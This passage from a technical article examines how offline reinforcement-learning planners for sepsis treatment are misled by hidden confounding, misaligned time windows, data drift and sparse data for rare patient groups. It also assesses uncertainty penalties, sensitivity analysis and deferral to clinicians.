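A learned dynamics model can learn only from the last row, where the drug seems to lower survival by 13 points. With 5,000 treated and 5,000 untreated patients, the 95% margin of error on that difference is only 1.6 points. A penalty of 0.6/√n subtracts 0.8 points from both options, so it can't change which one the planner chooses. The planner withholds the drug from everyone and predicts 84% survival. True survival would be 75%, below the 77.5% that clinicians achieved and the 80% that would result from giving everyone the drug.

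With a hundred times as many records, the margin of error would fall to 0.16 points, but the 13-point gap would remain. The models in an ensemble would make similar predictions, and held-out records would show the same pattern. Real records also contain fewer cases with a vasopressor than without one, so the penalty would be larger for the drug and would add to the bias.

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives the exact condition for a single decision. The records determine a new policy's value only if each treatment's importance weight (the policy's probability of giving it divided by the clinicians') is the same for all patients with the same recorded data. For a policy that never gives the drug, the weight on withholding it is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for patients with normal skin and 1/0.2 = 5 for those with mottled skin. The data don't distinguish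 these two groups, so adding more records of the same kind would not determine the policy's value.

The same problem appears in simulators. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag in which the learner can't see patients' glucose levels or diabetes status. Off-policy evaluation then overestimated how well the learned policy performed. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) treats confounding and poor coverage as separate problems, and argues that CQL can't handle confounding. In *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024), HyMOPO, a variant of MOPO that also uses a simulator, did much worse on a running robot when the records left out an influential variable. But the simulator HyMOPO used was also flawed, so confounding may not explain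 the whole drop.

### Bias against aggressive treatment

Grouping patients into states can discard a confounder that the hospital recorded, so the planner can't adjust for it. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that this loss of information biases learned policies against intervention. If a state mixes very sick patients, who get a lot of treatment and often die, with healthier ones, who get little and mostly survive, the planner will choose little treatment for both.

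Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how they grouped the patients, using 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement equal importance, so they first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of measurements that correlate most strongly with a second set of variables. The second set was the treatment given, the stage of sepsis and whether the patient survived. They then clustered patients into 200 states using the five sums with the strongest correlations. The measurements included each patient's treatment over the previous 12 hours, because normal blood pressure means something different in a patient who needs a drug to maintain it.

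After the change, patients in septic shock and patients not in shock were more often in different states. In the 15 states with the most shock, clinicians' typical vasopressor doses for the two groups also became more similar, so the states captured more of what clinicians were responding to.

This is a sensible repair, but Liu and colleagues don't show that it produced a better policy. Even with the new states, the estimated value of clinicians' care was not significantly different from that of giving every patient no vasopressors and minimal fluid. That is hard to believe for septic patients, and it is what we would expect to see if bias remained. Liu and colleagues note that the result could also arise because the model simulates clinicians by picking treatments at random within each state, which loses whatever the real clinicians knew about individual patients. The method also can't recover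 a sign like mottled skin unless some recorded measurement reflects it.

### Penalties for hidden confounding

One response is sensitivity analysis. As Steier explains, researchers assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors could influence the results, then calculate the range of values a policy could have. A wide range means they shouldn't trust the estimate without more information about those factors.

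Suppose researchers assume that half of the 10,000 patients had an 80% chance of receiving the drug and the other half had a 20% chance, but don't know which patients were in which half. The records are compatible with any survival rate from 60% to 90% if nobody gets the drug, and from 44% to 82% if everybody does. Because these ranges overlap, the records don't show whether survival is higher with or without the drug. A planner that compares the lower ends of the ranges would still withhold it.

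If we also assume, from clinical knowledge, that the patients whom clinicians treated more readily were at least as likely to die as the others, the ranges narrow to 60–84% without the drug and 71–82% with it. This assumption makes the lower end favour the drug, which is the right choice.

A related measure, the E-value, is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, applies it to a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. That study, of more than 14,000 patients, projected that following its model would cut the odds of death by 19%. An E-value of 1.46 means that a hidden factor could account for the whole benefit if patients with it were about 1.5 times as likely to receive vasopressin, and patients without it were about 1.5 times as likely to die. Mottled skin in the invented example is a stronger factor, but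 it hides a real benefit instead of creating a false one, because patients with it are four times as likely to get the drug and at least four times as likely to die.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, turn this kind of doubt into a penalty. They train several models, called "worlds", on the same records. Each world has its own hypothetical hidden variable, along with an account of how that variable affected treatment and outcomes. All the worlds have to reproduce the records, but they can disagree about what a different policy would achieve. The penalty is the variance of their Q-values:

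u(s,a) = variance over worlds w of Q_w(s,a)

Pace and colleagues prove that the total variance of a Q-value is the sum of an aleatoric part, an epistemic part and a third part they call "delphic", which remains even with unlimited data. Their program subtracts λu, where u is the delphic uncertainty, from the training target of CQL, which already has its own penalty for rare treatments.

An uncertainty penalty can only correct errors that make a treatment look too good. The mottled-skin records, for example, have two possible explanations. If there is no hidden variable, survival is 84% without the drug and 71% with it. If there is one, survival is 75% without the drug and 80% with it. The two estimates differ by 9 points for each option, so both options get the same penalty, and no value of λ would lead the planner to give the drug. If the estimates differed more for the drug, the penalty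 would make it look even worse, when confounding has already made it look too bad.

The method also assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout a patient's stay. This assumption suits diabetes better than mottled skin, which can come and go within hours. The size of the penalty depends on which worlds the designers train, and if none of them resembles the truth, they can all agree on a wrong prediction.

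Pace and colleagues first tested the method in the sepsis simulator with diabetes hidden. More data reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which was highest for vasopressors, the one treatment that diabetes confounded. The resulting policy beat CQL, and its advantage grew as the confounding became stronger.

They then used records from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and created confounders by deleting variables from the training data. They measured the strength of confounding by Γ, which is how many times more likely clinicians were to give a treatment to one kind of patient than to another. Γ is 4 in the mottled-skin example. The table shows some of the off-policy estimates, where higher is better.

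| Deleted from the training data | Γ | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Nothing | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty added between 2 and 6 points in every test with Γ above 11. Below that, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.4. Deleting all 14 variables lowered CQL's score by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovered about a third of that loss. Six clinicians also compared the policies' actions without knowing which policy chose them, and Pace and colleagues report that the ratings support the same conclusion.

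This is a fair test of the penalty, since the method is otherwise plain CQL and the evaluation could use the deleted variables. But the test can't correct for anything the hospital never recorded, which would distort both the training and the evaluation. The results for Γ around 4 are also discouraging, because confounding that strong was enough to reverse the drug's apparent effect in the example.

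*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses the same simulator but estimates from a proxy how strongly diabetes affects each step. The proxy worked well for simulated patients with diabetes but overstated the confounding for those without it, so the method underestimated how much patients without diabetes could have gained from better treatment. These results are averages over only ten patient courses.

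### Effects recorded before their causes

Mistakes in preparing the data can mislead a planner just as confounding does. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo describe a widespread one in *npj Digital Medicine* (2026). Many sepsis studies summarize a patient's measurements over a time window and treat that summary as the patient's state when clinicians chose the window's treatment. But the summary can include measurements taken later in the window, when the treatment may already have taken effect.

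Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 mmHg at 8:00 and 9:00. A nurse then starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 at 10:00, at 11:00 and throughout the next window. The four readings in the first window average 65, so the data show a rise from 65 to 75 after the drug. The drug actually raised the pressure from 55 to 75, which is twice the increase and starts from a much more dangerous pressure. If the summary used each window's last reading instead of the average, the drug would seem to have had no effect.

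Pairing each summary with the treatment given in the *following* window corrects this error. In their study of sepsis policies, Sun and Tang pair the state at noon with the treatment from noon to 16:00.

According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers his team examined contained the mistake, including one of his own earlier papers. The faulty policies would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy trained with the mistake left mortality unchanged, while correcting it lowered mortality by 8–10%. It is unclear from Emory's account whether this is a relative reduction or a fall in percentage points. If it is relative, mortality of 22% would fall by about 2 percentage points.

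Because every record has the same shift, more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong effect. The shift also leaves each treatment with about the same number of records, so a penalty based on counts hardly changes. If the test data have the same shift, the evaluation repeats the error and can overstate the policy's performance. Earlier sepsis results, including those in previous sections, are therefore hard to interpret without checking how each study paired states with treatments.

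The corrected pairing can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a high glucose reading at 13:00 leads a nurse to increase a patient's insulin at 13:20. The state before that decision comes from the window that ended at noon, and the 13:00 reading goes into the next state, so the high glucose looks like a result of the extra insulin. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in over 70% of the cases in MIMIC-IV where a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window. Wider windows made it more common.

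The researchers also measured the damage, using 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes in a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies. A simulated clinician made decisions at irregular intervals, and the researchers trained policies on the original records and on versions divided into regular steps. With the original timing, CQL and implicit Q-learning both did much better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, both did worse than the clinician, so CQL's pessimism did not prevent the failure. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure either. It was fairly accurate on the original records, but for policies trained on windowed data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as they achieved.

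Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times of decisions and using methods that allow for unequal gaps between them. They didn't test methods with a learned dynamics model. Their simulated clinician also made decisions at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. Shorter windows may solve part of the problem. Sun and Tang found that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable sepsis policies overall, though this depended on how they modelled clinicians' behaviour.

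### Changes after the records end

The MIMIC-III records end in 2012, and researchers were still training sepsis policies on them in 2025. A penalty calculated from those records measures how familiar a treatment was to clinicians at the time, not whether the treatment still has the same effect.

Suppose a hospital replaces its heart pumps with ones that move 15% more blood at every level. The new pump's level 6 is roughly the old pump's level 7, but the penalty stays close to zero because the records contain thousands of hours at "level 6". A change in other care can cause the same problem. If patients now get antibiotics two hours earlier, a fluid dose that used to be right for a certain blood pressure may be too large.

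An uncertainty penalty rises only when a change makes the inputs look unusual, and such a change may be harmless. If a laboratory adopts a test that gives lactate readings 20% higher, ordinary patients may appear to be in rarely recorded states, and predictions for them may get large penalties, although their condition is the same.

The hospital can detect a change in a treatment's effect by comparing predictions with new outcomes, but this takes time. If the model predicts 80% survival and the true rate has fallen to 75%, the hospital needs about 530 patients on that treatment to detect the difference by the usual trial standards. For a rare treatment that could take years, and practice may change again in the meantime.

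### Who pays for caution?

When a penalty does respond to sparse data, patients from rarely recorded groups get the most cautious recommendations. Suppose a newer treatment works for 85% of patients and the usual one for 80%, in both a common group and a rare one. Clinicians gave the newer treatment to a fifth of each group, and the recorded success rates happen to equal the true ones. With a penalty of 0.6/√n, the scores are:

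| Group | Newer treatment: patients | Score | Usual treatment: patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 0.84 | 8,000 | 0.79 |
| Rare | 20 | 0.72 | 80 | 0.73 |

Only the common group gets the better treatment. The rare group loses 5 percentage points, but the average over all 10,100 patients falls by only 0.05 points, so the loss wouldn't be visible in a study that reports one overall figure. The gap may also persist, because keeping the rare group on usual treatment produces no new records of how those patients respond to the alternative.

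The planner's caution is reasonable because, with only 20 patients in the rare group on the newer treatment and 80 on the usual one, the estimated difference in success rates is typically off by about 9 percentage points. Pooling the rare group with the common one reduces this error and works if the two groups respond alike. But if the newer treatment helps only 60% of the rare group, the pooled success rate is still about 85%. Because that estimate is based on 2,020 patients, the penalty is tiny, and the planner gives the rare group a treatment with a success rate 20 points lower for them than that of the usual one.

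Pooling is often unintentional. Liu and colleagues note that clustering assigns an unusual patient to the nearest state, even if most patients in that state are very different. The penalty then reflects how many patients are in the state rather than how many resemble this one.

### Leaving the decision to clinicians

The usual reply is that the system should defer to the clinician, making no recommendation, when it is too uncertain. In the example above, deferring for the rare group would give those patients clinicians' existing mix of treatments, which succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 80% if the planner put everyone on the usual treatment. The gain would be larger if clinicians could tell which patients need the newer treatment. But deferral wouldn't remove the inequality, because treatment would still succeed for 85% of the common group.

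The best argument for deferral is that clinicians know things that aren't in the record. Clinicians save 77.5% of the mottled-skin patients when the decision is left to them, and the planner saves 75%. But a system that defers only when u is high would never defer for these patients, because both options have 5,000 records and u is low. It would need a different trigger, such as overlapping ranges from a sensitivity analysis.

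Liu and colleagues built a milder form of deferral into their sepsis system. They refitted the model to 100 resamples of the patients and sorted treatments into three groups: those significantly worse than the model's first choice, those not clearly worse, and those that no clinician had tried in that state. The clinician could then choose among several acceptable treatments, and had more to choose from where the estimates were uncertain.

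The system was more restrictive than this suggests. It rejected 69.9% of the treatments clinicians had given, with 99% confidence. Some of those treatments may have been mistakes, but the same model rated minimal treatment as highly as clinicians' care, so much of its confidence is probably misplaced. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can't detect biases in the data. Adding a reward for short-term improvement in the patient's predicted risk of death lowered the share of rejected treatments only to 64.0%.

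They didn't test whether clinicians make better decisions when they see such a range. Evidence from elsewhere is also scarce, since only three of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed tested their system prospectively on patients. A trial of deferral would also have to follow the patients for whom the system gave no advice, because clinicians may come to rely on the system and get less practice with the cases it leaves to them.
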